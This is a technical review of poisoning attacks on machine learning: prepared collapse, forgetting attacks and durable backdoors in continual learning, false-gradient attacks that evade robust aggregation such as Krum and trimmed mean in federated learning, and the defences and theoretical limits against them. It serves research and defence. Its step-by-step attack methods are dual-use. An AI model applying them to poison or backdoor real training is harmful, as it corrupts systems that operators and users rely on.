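A gradient step on a batch B changes the loss on other data V by approximately −β∇L(V)·∇L(B), where β is the learning rate and · is the dot product. Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so the dot product is positive and learning from B also reduces the loss on V. During the preparation phase, the attacker alters earlier batches to push the model towards parameters where the dot product is negative, while keeping their gradients close to those of the unaltered batches to preserve accuracy. A step on B then increases the loss on V, even if B is clean.

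Pang and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 that classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. In their most dramatic result, from a simulation of federated learning, the attacker altered gradients directly. After 20,000 clean steps and 1,000 preparation steps, the model was still 82.09% accurate. One step on a clean batch then reduced its accuracy to 27.66%. Without preparation, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

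In both cases, the server clipped gradients, scaling down any gradient longer than a set limit. Tighter clipping stopped the unprepared attack but only weakened the prepared one. The table gives accuracy after the final step for one setting of each attack.

| Limit on gradient length | One poisoned batch, no preparation | Clean batch after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.12% | 21.73% |
| 10 | 72.07% | 27.66% |
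| 1 | 83.39% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.68% | 80.98% |

The tightest limit stopped most of the damage here, but Pang and colleagues also found that clipping slows honest training.

An attacker who can only alter images does far less harm. When the changes were too small for people to notice easily and the learner's settings were left alone, the final step lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points. The largest drop, from 80.02% to 71.10%, required the attacker to poison the final batch as well. In another test, altering only 10% of each batch still lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Four anomaly detectors rated the preparation images as less unusual than ordinary poisoned ones, which makes them harder to filter out.

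The attacker also has to see the current parameters and know the contents of B throughout the preparation, because every altered batch is computed using B. An attacker who can supply a whole batch could arrange this, but one who contributes a few items among many from strangers probably could not. Pang and colleagues measured accuracy immediately after the final step, so it is unclear how quickly further training on clean data would repair the model. An operator could instead restore a saved copy, but a copy from just before the collapse would still be fragile. A safe copy would have to predate the preparation, during which accuracy gave little sign that anything was wrong.

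## Making a continual learner forget, and when defence is possible

Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks without full access to the earlier ones. A classifier might learn to tell 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, while its operator deletes each task's images after training to save storage or protect privacy. Gradient steps reduce the loss only on the current examples, so they overwrite parameters that earlier tasks depend on. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) trained a network this way on pairs of digits in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, and its accuracy on each pair dropped to 0% soon after it moved on to the next.

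There are two usual remedies. One is to penalise change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known version, estimates how important each parameter is to earlier tasks and minimises

loss on the new task + λ × Σ importance(i) × (θ(i) − θ_old(i))².

A larger λ preserves more old knowledge but limits how much the model can learn. The other remedy is replay, which mixes earlier examples into the new training data. The operator either stores some of them or trains a second model to generate imitations.

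An attack that makes a model forget earlier tasks is hard for the operator to detect, because without data from those tasks the operator can measure accuracy only on the current one.

### Getting past a penalty on change

A penalty limits how far important parameters move, but a short move in the wrong direction can still ruin performance on an old task. Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, cause such a move by slightly altering the new task's images without changing their labels. The altered images produce a gradient that points in nearly the same direction as the gradient from mislabelled old images, so training on the new task also trains the model to misclassify the old one. Adding mislabelled old images directly would have the same effect, but they would look out of place in the new training data. Under their attack,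 accuracy on the targeted task dropped significantly for three penalty-based learners, including EWC.

Their attacker knows the model's parameters and has data from both the new task and the targeted one, but doesn't know the importance values. A follow-up by the same researchers, *PACOL* (2023), found that false labels did much more damage in continual learning than in ordinary training. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022) also makes a learner forget one chosen task while it learns the new one well, but its attacker needs the data from every task.

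*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for old data by reconstructing it from the model. The attacker adjusts artificial images until the model confidently assigns them to an old class and their internal features match averages stored in the network. The attacker then looks for small changes to the new task's images that will raise the loss on these reconstructions after training. Solving this exactly would require tracing the victim's whole training run, so the attacker looks only one gradient step ahead. The attacker also plans for ordinary training, without knowing which penalty the victim uses.

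Abbasi and colleagues measure forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks between when the model learned each one and the end of training. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks and poisoned the last one. Forgetting under EWC rose from 5.2 to 28.8 percentage points, about as much as when the attacker had the real old images. Increasing EWC's penalty weakened the attack only slightly and made the learner much worse overall.

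The attack is less stealthy than this suggests. On a harder data set of 20 tasks, one penalty-based learner's forgetting rose from 1.1 points with clean data to 8.0 with random noise and 28.0 with the poison. But the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range, which people would probably notice. Accuracy on the new task also fell, from 59.4% to 22.6%. A "cautious" version, designed to preserve that accuracy, still reduced it to 37.8%. An operator who knew roughly what accuracy to expect on the new task would have reason to investigate.

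*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with far less access, who can see the current task but not the model or any other task. This attacker applies a standard image corruption, such as blur, to every image in half of the task's classes and leaves the labels correct. The network can then use the blur to tell classes apart instead of learning what the images show. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that this false cue also makes later tasks harder to learn.

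They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned half of the third task, which is 10% of the data set. The table compares accuracy at the end of the sequence for joint training, in which the model trains on all classes seen so far together, and Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the model's old outputs.

| Training method | Data | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks |
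|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Clean | 93.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| Joint training | Poisoned | 46.2% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Clean | 50.2% | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Poisoned | 41.9% | 43.8% | 50.2% |

In joint training, the damage stayed within the poisoned task because the model kept training on clean images of everything else. In the continual learner, it spread to tasks the attacker had not poisoned. The same attack lowered EWC's overall accuracy only from 18.2% to 14.8%, but EWC was already close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

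The attacker needs nearly complete control of the chosen classes. On CIFAR-100, corrupting 80% of their images did much less harm than corrupting all of them, perhaps because the blur was no longer a perfect cue. Raising the penalty strength λ from 1 to 10 increased the performance loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points and reduced it on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4.

Checking accuracy on held-out images doesn't help if those images come from the same poisoned source. Pawlak and colleagues therefore save the model before each task and compare its internal activations before and after training. If the activations changed more than they did on a clean reference task, the operator restores the saved copy and skips the task. The method caught 80% of attacks that corrupted every class and 60% of those that corrupted half the classes.

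Its overall accuracy was 92.3% for the first attack and 86.2% for the second. However, 92% of the test tasks were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. With that share of clean tasks, eight of every 100 tasks are poisoned. The method would catch about six of the eight under the first attack and five under the second. It would also raise about six false alarms under the first attack and eleven under the second, and the operator would lose a clean task each time.

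### Turning replay against the learner

Storing old examples counters Pawlak and colleagues' attack by making training more like training on all tasks at once. They point out that this protection is partly an artefact of their set-up, in which only one task is poisoned, so all the stored examples from earlier tasks are clean.

When a learner uses a generator to recreate examples from old tasks, an attacker can exploit the generator's mistakes. Kang and colleagues give some of a task's images false labels and add a faint trigger to each, using a different pattern every time. While the task is current, the classifier associates the false labels with the triggers and still classifies ordinary images correctly. The generator then learns to imitate the same data, but it reproduces the wrongly labelled images without most of the triggers. During the next task, the classifier trains on these imitations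 and learns to give ordinary images the false labels. The finished model makes mistakes without any trigger, so this is not a backdoor attack, although it uses the same technique.

When 25% of each task's digit images had a false label and a trigger, accuracy stayed near 100% on the current pair of digits but fell to about 25% on earlier pairs. Another 15% of the images had correct labels and triggers made for other images, to teach the classifier that only a matching trigger counts. False labels without triggers on 25% of the images would have been easy to spot, because accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onwards. On CIFAR-10, the poison completely cancelled the benefit of replay, and accuracy on earlier tasks fell to 0%.

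In Kang and colleagues' attack, the attacker can modify the current task's data but cannot see the victim model's weights or the images it replays. The attacker designs the poison on surrogate models. It is unclear how well the attack works at low poisoning rates. With 5% of each task mislabelled, accuracy on earlier digits stayed above 70% in one test but fell to 35% in another, where the surrogate's design differed from the victim's.

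Direct evidence supports the explanation about vanishing triggers. When 90% of the training images carried a trigger of this kind, only 40% of the generated images did, whereas a fixed white square appeared almost as often in the generated images as in the training images. Filtering outliers from the generated images helped only a little, and accuracy on earlier tasks still fell below 50%.

In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) describe an attack that leaves every image and label unchanged. The attacker is an insider who controls only which stored examples the learner replays. They can read the stored labels and a log of recent losses, but not the model's weights or the new task's data. An auditor checks that the number of replayed examples stays fixed and that the mix of classes stays close to the mix in storage. Within those limits, the attacker replays more examples from classes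 with high recent losses and fewer from the others, which the model then forgets.

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a basic replay learner fell from 50.4% to 29.3% or 25.1%, depending on how the auditor measured the difference in class mix. The best of the four learners fell from 65.2% to 34.2% or 32.3%. These drops are surprisingly large for such small changes. For the basic learner, 95% of batches used at most about 5% of the permitted difference, or no more than one or two images in a batch of 50.

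Within each class, the attack also favours replaying images with high recorded losses, which an audit of class counts cannot detect. This selection may cause much of the damage. If so, auditors should also check how often the learner replays each example.

### Blocking a task that has not arrived yet

Pawlak and colleagues' poison harmed later tasks without targeting a specific one. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) try to stop a model from learning a particular future task. In their simplest attack, the operator teaches one digit at a time, and the attacker labels all the 2s as "9" before the real 9s arrive. This lowered accuracy on the later digit by up to 62 points, even though the learner stored old examples. On CIFAR-10, the drop reached 40 points for a learner that adds a new network component for each task.

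A second attack keeps the label "2" but replaces the images with 9s. It lowered accuracy on the later digit by up to 60 points and worked best when the attacker poisoned the first task. On CIFAR-10, it mainly increased forgetting, by up to about 25 points. Both attacks need little knowledge of the model, but they replace all the labels or images of a class, so anyone who looked at the data would notice.

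Kluss and Bunzel also tested four subtler attacks, which use a copy of the model to make small changes to images. Two poison the targeted task's own data and brought its accuracy close to zero. The other two poison the task before it and were much weaker. One raised accuracy on the targeted task in five of eight cases for one learner, and the other lowered it by at most about 10 points. There is good evidence that crude poison can block a future task, but not yet that inconspicuous poison can.

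### Backdoors that survive later tasks

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the learner to remember it. Umer and Polikar's *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) extended an earlier backdoor attack on EWC to other penalty-based learners and to generative replay. The methods these learners use to preserve old knowledge also helped the attacker.

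Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, explain how methods that reduce forgetting can also preserve a backdoor. A penalty on changing parameters protects any that encode the backdoor along with the useful ones. Replay can repeatedly train the learner on stored images that contain the trigger. Some learners give each task its own component and freeze it afterwards, along with any backdoor inside it.

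Ordinary backdoors can fade as training continues, so newer attacks target the parts of a network that change least. Sharshar and colleagues cite a 2025 attack of this type that needed to poison only about 4% of the data. One version poisons a single task and stays inactive until a chosen class appears in a later task.

Because a backdoor is hard to remove later, Lin and colleagues filter each task before training on it. They extract features with a frozen, pretrained network and use them to split each class into two clusters. Images that share a trigger tend to form the tighter cluster, so the learner sets that one aside. It later readmits images whose labels it can correct reliably. To avoid splitting naturally varied classes, the method usually keeps the whole class if the smaller cluster contains more than 35% of it. If the trigger differs from image to image, as it does in Kang and colleagues'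 work, the poisoned images might not form a tight cluster.

### What one poisoned task leaves behind

A learner with a single weight shows how long poison lasts under a penalty. Suppose each task supplies one label y, and training chooses the w that minimises ½(w − y)² + ½h(w − w_old)², where h is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w_new = (y + h × w_old) / (1 + h).

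Suppose the true value is 0 and there is no random noise. With h = 9, the new weight is one tenth of the label plus nine tenths of the old weight. If the attacker shifts one task's label by 10, the weight moves from 0 to 1. Each clean task then multiplies the error by 0.9, so after ten clean tasks the error is about 0.35.

If the attacker shifts every tenth task by 10, the average label is 1. The average error b then satisfies b = (1 + hb)/(1 + h), so b = 1 for any fixed h.

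| Penalty h | Error from one poisoned task | Share left after ten clean tasks | Long-run error if every tenth task is poisoned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0 to 10 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 35% | 0.60 to 1.54 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.96 to 1.05 | 1 |

A stronger penalty spreads the error more evenly over time but does not reduce its average. It also slows learning from clean data. If the true value changed, the learner with h = 99 would have made only 10% of the adjustment after ten tasks.

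This learner cannot tell the attack from concept drift or other real differences between tasks. Suppose the correct label in one task out of ten is 10. The single weight with the smallest total squared error over all tasks is then 1, which is also the weight the attack produces. The labels are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them whether 0 or 1 is the better answer. An operator who knew that honest tasks never differ could discard the odd label, but this would not work if the attacker shifted every label by 1, because no label would stand out.

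### Which attacks have a provable defence

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, generalise this example to models with many weights. At task t, the learner chooses the w that minimises

average loss on task t + ½ (w − w(t−1))ᵀ H(t) (w − w(t−1)).

The matrix H(t) replaces h and can penalise movement more in some directions than in others. Hu and Duan treat the choice of H(t) as a zero-sum game. The attacker knows the current model and data, and adds a perturbation η(t) whose average squared size is at most M. The attacker tries to maximise the excess risk, and the defender chooses H(t) to minimise it. The excess risk is how much worse the model does over all tasks so far than the best single model would.

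They classify attacks along three axes, according to what happens as the number of tasks T grows:

- **Frequency:** an attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks K grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays below a fixed limit.
- **Magnitude:** an attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly or not at all.
- **Shift:** a shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average, while a non-shifted one only adds noise with an average of zero.

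A defence succeeds if the excess risk converges to zero.

| Frequency | Magnitude | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Convergence, with a check on successive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence |

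The proof for the first row uses the one-weight learner, with the attacker shifting every label by the same amount Δ. To converge on clean data, the learner must eventually eliminate its initial error, which it can do only by giving the labels nearly all the influence on its weight. Under the attack, its error then approaches Δ.

Defence against non-shifted attacks depends on how well the noise averages out. Averaging over T tasks can reduce the noise variance M to M/T at best, which approaches zero only if M grows more slowly than T. An existing form of the penalty converges in the bounded case. Hu and Duan's version converges faster in a special case by penalising movement most in the directions where noise would do the most harm.

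For some problems, no learner with this type of update is guaranteed to converge. This is a narrower result than showing that no defence is possible, because it does not rule out learners that store trusted examples or get information from elsewhere.

### Comparing two successive updates

An infrequent attacker can still do lasting harm with a single huge shift, so the learner has to detect the poisoned task and reject it. Unusually large updates are an unreliable sign of poisoning. In the one-weight example with h = 9, ten poisoned tasks in a row move the weight from 0 to 6.5. The tenth moves it by only 0.39, while the next clean task moves it back by 0.65, so an operator who looked only at the size of updates would find the clean task more suspicious.

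Hu and Duan's task-to-task check combines the last two updates so that the effect of everything before them cancels out. For the one-weight learner, their score simplifies to

d(t) = |(1 + h)(w(t) − w(t−1)) − h(w(t−1) − w(t−2))|.

By the update rule, the first term equals y(t) − w(t−1) and the second equals y(t−1) − w(t−1). The score is therefore |y(t) − y(t−1)|, the difference between the two latest labels, regardless of the model's earlier state. An isolated task shifted by 10 scores 10. With many weights, the check makes a similar comparison in the directions that both tasks' data cover. The check fails against a constant shift in every task because the difference between labels stays at zero.

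In practice, the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set multiple of its recent average. Since either of the last two tasks could be the poisoned one, it discards both updates and restores the model to its state before them. For the proof, Hu and Duan calculate the threshold from the noise level, so that the probability of any false alarm between clean tasks is at most ε. With K poisoned tasks out of T, the final error is then at most proportional to K²/(εT), so doubling K requires four times as many tasks overall for the same guarantee.

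They tested the check by poisoning 10 out of 100 tasks, on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained network in which only the last layer kept training, and on CIFAR-10 with a network trained from scratch. The check detected every attack, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of a learner trained without poison. This is better than the theory guarantees, since K²/T is already 1 here and the bound is therefore weak. The test also shows a limit of the categories, because 10 poisoned tasks in 100 count as infrequent if the attacker then stops, but as frequent if the attacker continues at the same rate.

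A learner that stored old examples did better than EWC against these occasional shifts, because the clean examples limited their effect. But it did much worse than the penalty-based learners against frequent, carefully aimed noise.

The convergence guarantees assume that the model is linear, the attacker changes only labels, and the noise in honest labels averages zero with a known variance. They also require every direction in the data to appear in a fixed share of the tasks. For the faster convergence against frequent noise, the tasks' data must also vary along the same fixed directions. Large neural networks satisfy these conditions only approximately.

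The most restrictive assumption is that all honest tasks share the same true weights, since operators often use continual learning because their tasks differ. A real change between two tasks raises the score, as poison does. An operator who expects such changes has to set a higher threshold, which also lets the attacker make larger shifts without raising an alarm.

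## Sending false gradients in collaborative training

A continual learner computes its own updates, so an attacker can influence it only through the data. In most federated learning, the participants compute the updates, and the server combines them without being able to check them.

In the simplest kind of round, each participant returns one gradient. The server combines these into a single gradient F and takes the step θ ← θ − βF, with learning rate β. In federated averaging, each participant takes several local steps, and the server combines the results in the same way.

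Suppose ten participants train a model in which one parameter is at 5 and β is 0.1. If all ten send a gradient of 1, the parameter falls to 4.9. If an attacker controls one of them and sends −19, the average becomes (9 − 19)/10 = −1, and the parameter rises to 5.1.

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that one attacker can produce any result U this way. For a plain average of n gradients, the attacker sends nU minus the sum of the others, which here is 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The same method works for any weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights. Producing exactly U requires knowing the other gradients, but an attacker who only wants to stop the training can send any enormous number.

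### Rules that limit outliers

The coordinate-wise median sorts the values that participants send for each parameter and takes the middle one. In the example, it stays at 1 whether the attacker sends −19 or −19 million. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of attackers the server expects. With f = 1, it drops the −19 and one of the 1s, and the remaining eight values average 1.

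Another approach is for the server to choose one participant's whole gradient. It could pick the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two attackers working together can defeat this rule. Suppose eight honest participants send 1, one attacker sends −17, and the other sends −1, the average of all ten gradients. The total squared distance is 288 for the −1 and 328 for each honest gradient, so the server picks the attacker's −1.

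Their own rule, Krum, ignores the most distant gradients:

1. For each gradient, the server computes the squared distance to every other gradient.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances to get the gradient's score.
3. It uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the rest.

With n = 10 and f = 2, each score is the sum of six squared distances. The honest gradients score 0, the −1 scores 24 and the −17 scores 1,876, so Krum returns 1. Multi-Krum repeats this selection, removing each winner from the pool, until it has m gradients to average. Its proof requires n − m > 2f + 2, which allows at most three gradients here.

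Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n participants are attackers, and honest gradients drawn independently from the same distribution. The true gradient must also be long compared with the typical error in an honest participant's estimate, about 4.8 times as long when one of ten participants is an attacker. Gradients shrink as a model approaches a good solution, so this condition eventually fails. The proof therefore shows only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small.

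Discarding all but one gradient lowers accuracy when participants have different data. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared the rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum, which keeps a single gradient, reached only 46.9%.

### Staying inside the honest spread

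These rules all rely on false gradients being far from the honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that keeps them close. Suppose the honest gradients for one parameter have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The attackers, 20% of participants, all send −0.65, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about 7% of honest participants send something even lower, so −0.65 does not stand out. The average becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.65) = −0.05, and the parameter moves the wrong way.

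Robust rules do slightly worse here than the average. With many participants, the median is about −0.06. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 20% is about −0.09, because the top trim removes only honest values, while the bottom trim leaves in some of the attackers' values.

Krum fails because the attackers all send the same false gradient. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of σ in each of d parameters. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2dσ². A false gradient that is one standard deviation from the mean in every parameter is also about 2dσ² from each honest gradient, but the distance between any two attackers' gradients is zero. With 10 attackers among 51 participants, Krum scores each gradient by adding up its squared distances to the 39 nearest others, and it chooses the gradient with the lowest score. An attacker's score is about 60dσ²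 and an honest participant's is about 78dσ², so Krum chooses the false gradient and the attackers control the whole step.

Baruch and colleagues tested a shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR-10 with 51 participants, about 20% of them attackers. Their small network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack.

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Accuracy left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
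| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan (repeated Krum, then a trimmed mean) | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain average did best, but a single huge gradient defeats it, so a server cannot safely rely on it. Baruch and colleagues suggest that attackers who don't know the server's rule could cover both cases by having one attacker send a huge gradient while the others stay within the spread of the honest gradients.

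The attackers need only the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients. They can estimate both by computing honest gradients on their own data, provided it resembles everyone else's. Earlier work mostly assumed that attackers could see what all the other participants sent.

### A limit on every rule

The attack can do more damage when honest participants' gradients differ more from one another. It did less damage on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues attribute this to the digit task being easier, so that participants' gradients soon point in similar directions.

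Larger models also make false gradients easier to hide. According to *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), a gradient computed from m examples typically differs from the true gradient by about σ√(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and σ is the standard deviation of each gradient entry across examples. With a million parameters and 50 examples, that is 141σ. An attacker can therefore change every entry slightly and send a false gradient that is no further from the true one than an honest gradient is.

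More examples would reduce this error, but not the real differences between people. Phone users complete "my name is" in different ways however much they type. Attackers can exploit such differences by copying one honest participant's gradient, which gives that participant's data extra weight. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes this method, called the mimic attack, in its benchmark. A filter that examines gradients one at a time cannot reject the copies without also rejecting the original.

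A server with its own clean data could check whether each gradient improves the model. But *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) objects that collecting such data may undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues state a limit that applies to every rule. Suppose N participants each send a vector of length at most Δ, and up to f of them are attackers whom the server cannot identify. The goal is to estimate the average of the N − f honest vectors. No rule can guarantee a squared error of at most f²Δ²/(2(N − f)²) for every set of vectors and every possible choice of attackers.

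The proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same numbers. Nine participants send 1, the tenth sends −1, and one of the ten is an attacker. If the attacker is the tenth, the average of the honest values is 1. If the attacker is one of the nine, it is 7/9, or about 0.78. The server can't tell which case it is in, so its answer will be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them. In general, the unavoidable error is fΔ/(N − f).

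This is a worst-case result for a server that has no information except the vectors and for honest participants who may differ by as much as Δ allows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that training can resist poisoning when honest participants are in the majority and each has plenty of data from the same distribution. They argue that language data do not meet this condition.

They also give an example with a trillion parameters and one attacker per thousand participants, in which the squared error cannot fall below about a million. This corresponds to an error of about 1,000, which is small relative to the permitted length Δ. The example takes Δ to be about √d, or one million, so the error is 0.1% of it. Spread evenly over all parameters, the error is 0.001 each, where honest values can be around 1. But the attacker can choose the direction of the error and repeat it every round, and the theorem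 does not determine how much accuracy the model would lose.

### How many participants an attacker can control

The limit also depends on f, and researchers disagree most about how large f can realistically be. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, point out that published attacks often assume control of 20% or more of the participants. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones. They put the practical maximum at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for gradient attacks, which require breaking into the phone's software.

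Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones. At their estimate of about $25 per phone, that is $2.5 million before the cost of avoiding detection and keeping up with changes to the app. They argue that a team able to do this could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

Their main finding is that norm bounding, a simple defence, is enough against availability attacks. It clips each participant's update, just as Pang and colleagues clipped gradients. In the ten-participant example, a limit of 1 changes −19 to −1, and the average becomes 0.8. When attackers controlled up to 1% of participants, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did no better, although they need more computation. But in a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% attackers, accuracy fell by under 5 points with norm bounding and did not fall with the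 other two rules.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also call plain averaging highly robust in practice, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gradient attacks by 0.01% of participants lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. Each figure is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a temporary collapse would not show up.

Plain averaging withstood attacks mainly because the server rarely picked an attacker. If 0.01% of all participants are attackers and the server draws 50 participants per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But Shejwalkar and colleagues say deployed systems may draw up to 5,000. At the same share of attackers, about 39% of those rounds would include one, who could ruin the model with a single enormous gradient.

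The percentages also apply better to huge systems than to small ones, because a single phone in a federation of 1,000 is 0.1% of the participants.

Critics reply that an attacker doesn't have to break into real phones. *MPAF* (2022) introduced an attack using fake participants that have only the global model the server sends them. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, propose running them in Android emulators on a laptop. They also found that one reason earlier attacks had seemed weak was that the false updates kept changing direction between rounds and partly cancelled out. In one test, over 35% of the signs in MPAF's updates flipped from each round to the next.

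PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, then keeps pushing it that way throughout training. Over 1,000 rounds, equal pushes in a constant direction move a parameter 1,000 steps, while pushes whose direction is chosen at random each round typically move it about 32. The attacker watches whether the global model is moving as intended and sends smaller updates if the server seems to be filtering them out. Xie and colleagues report that the attack broke eight defences, including norm bounding, and often reduced the model to random guessing.

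This answers the objection about cost only in part. The experiment that motivated the attack had one fake participant for every five real ones. At that ratio, an attack on Gboard would need 200 million emulated phones, although an attack on a federation of 1,000 phones would need only 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this case by assuming that operators can keep out fake accounts. Large platforms do face huge numbers of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite 6 billion that Facebook removed in 2019, though these were social media accounts, not phones that had passed a device check.

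Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 support parts of both positions. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers that propose defences. About 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models resist poisoning unusually well, and 40% used simplistic attacks. Many defences may therefore be weaker than reported.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-tested six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions. The server drew 10 of 100 participants at random each round. Participants differed in their data, computing power and connections, and attackers made up 1–10% of them. The researchers averaged each attack's success rate over the last tenth of training instead of using the rate in the last round.

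Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many data sets under idealised conditions, but results varied widely under realistic ones. On one set of tabular data, an attack that uses rare inputs stayed effective while three others did poorly. On images and text, several attacks still had high success rates. Increasing the share of attackers did not reliably make the attacks more successful.

Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the risk but that backdoors remain a real threat. Their range of 1–10% is still far above the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. Chen and colleagues tested without a defence, which matches current software, since 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms they list offer no protection against poisoning. They did not report results for availability attacks, so their test does not settle the original argument about those.

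Gboard is the usual example in this dispute, but it is now a poor one because a malicious phone in Google's newer system can only poison data. The threat may remain, because researchers have proved that for some simple models, poisoned data can do as much harm as false gradients.

### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

An attacker who plants a backdoor needs less influence than one who wants to ruin the model, because the model only has to learn one extra association. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the model replacement attack, in which the attacker trains a backdoor into a copy of the global model and scales up the resulting update to offset the server's averaging. With ten equally weighted participants and a server learning rate of 1, the attacker multiplies the update by ten. If the honest updates are close to zero, the global model then becomes nearly identical to the attacker's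 copy. Norm bounding counters this by shrinking the enlarged update.

An attacker can be harder to detect by sending false gradients that stay within the normal variation among honest ones. Baruch and colleagues used this method to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, with attackers making up 24% of participants and shifting their gradients by only 0.2 standard deviations. The trigger worked on 81% of test images under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum, but on only 7% under plain averaging. The pattern reversed with stronger settings on handwritten digits, where the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging.

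Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that an attacker who controls just 0.1% of the participants can plant a backdoor by blending in with honest updates for enough rounds. This does not contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose conclusions concern availability attacks, but it means operators cannot apply those conclusions to backdoors.

Once the attacker leaves, updates from honest participants gradually overwrite the parameters that encode the backdoor. The Neurotoxin attack slows this by changing mainly parameters that those participants rarely update. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after 400 rounds. Neurotoxin's backdoor gradually faded, while the backdoor from a newer attack, whose trigger the attackers kept optimising during training, remained effective.

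The backdoor in *SPA* (2025) makes images with the trigger resemble the target class in the network's internal features, so honest training is less likely to undo it. Three malicious participants attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. The backdoor then worked more than 90% of the time until the experiment ended at round 3,000, so it is unknown how much longer it would have lasted.

A weaker backdoor can outlast a stronger one. *STAIN-FL* (2026) compared continuous poisoning with occasional, gradual poisoning. After the attacks stopped, the success rate settled below 25% within 53 rounds for the continuous attack, but only after 250 rounds for the gradual one. In the most persistent case, under federated averaging, the success rate had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds.

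## Turning a false gradient into training data

If a server collects examples and computes the gradients itself, an attacker can't submit false gradients. How much this protects the model depends on whether the attacker can do the same damage by choosing which examples to submit.

### An equivalence for convex models

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that examples can do as much as gradients in one family of systems. In personalised federated learning, each user has a local model and the server maintains a global model that links them. Training minimises

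Σ (loss of θ(n) on user n's data) + Σ R(ρ, θ(n)),

where θ(n) is user n's local model, ρ is the global model, and the penalty R grows as the two move apart. A common choice is λ‖ρ − θ(n)‖², the squared distance times a constant λ. With a very large λ, the local models all become nearly identical and the system behaves like ordinary federated learning. In each round, users update their local models and send the server the gradient of the penalty with respect to ρ.

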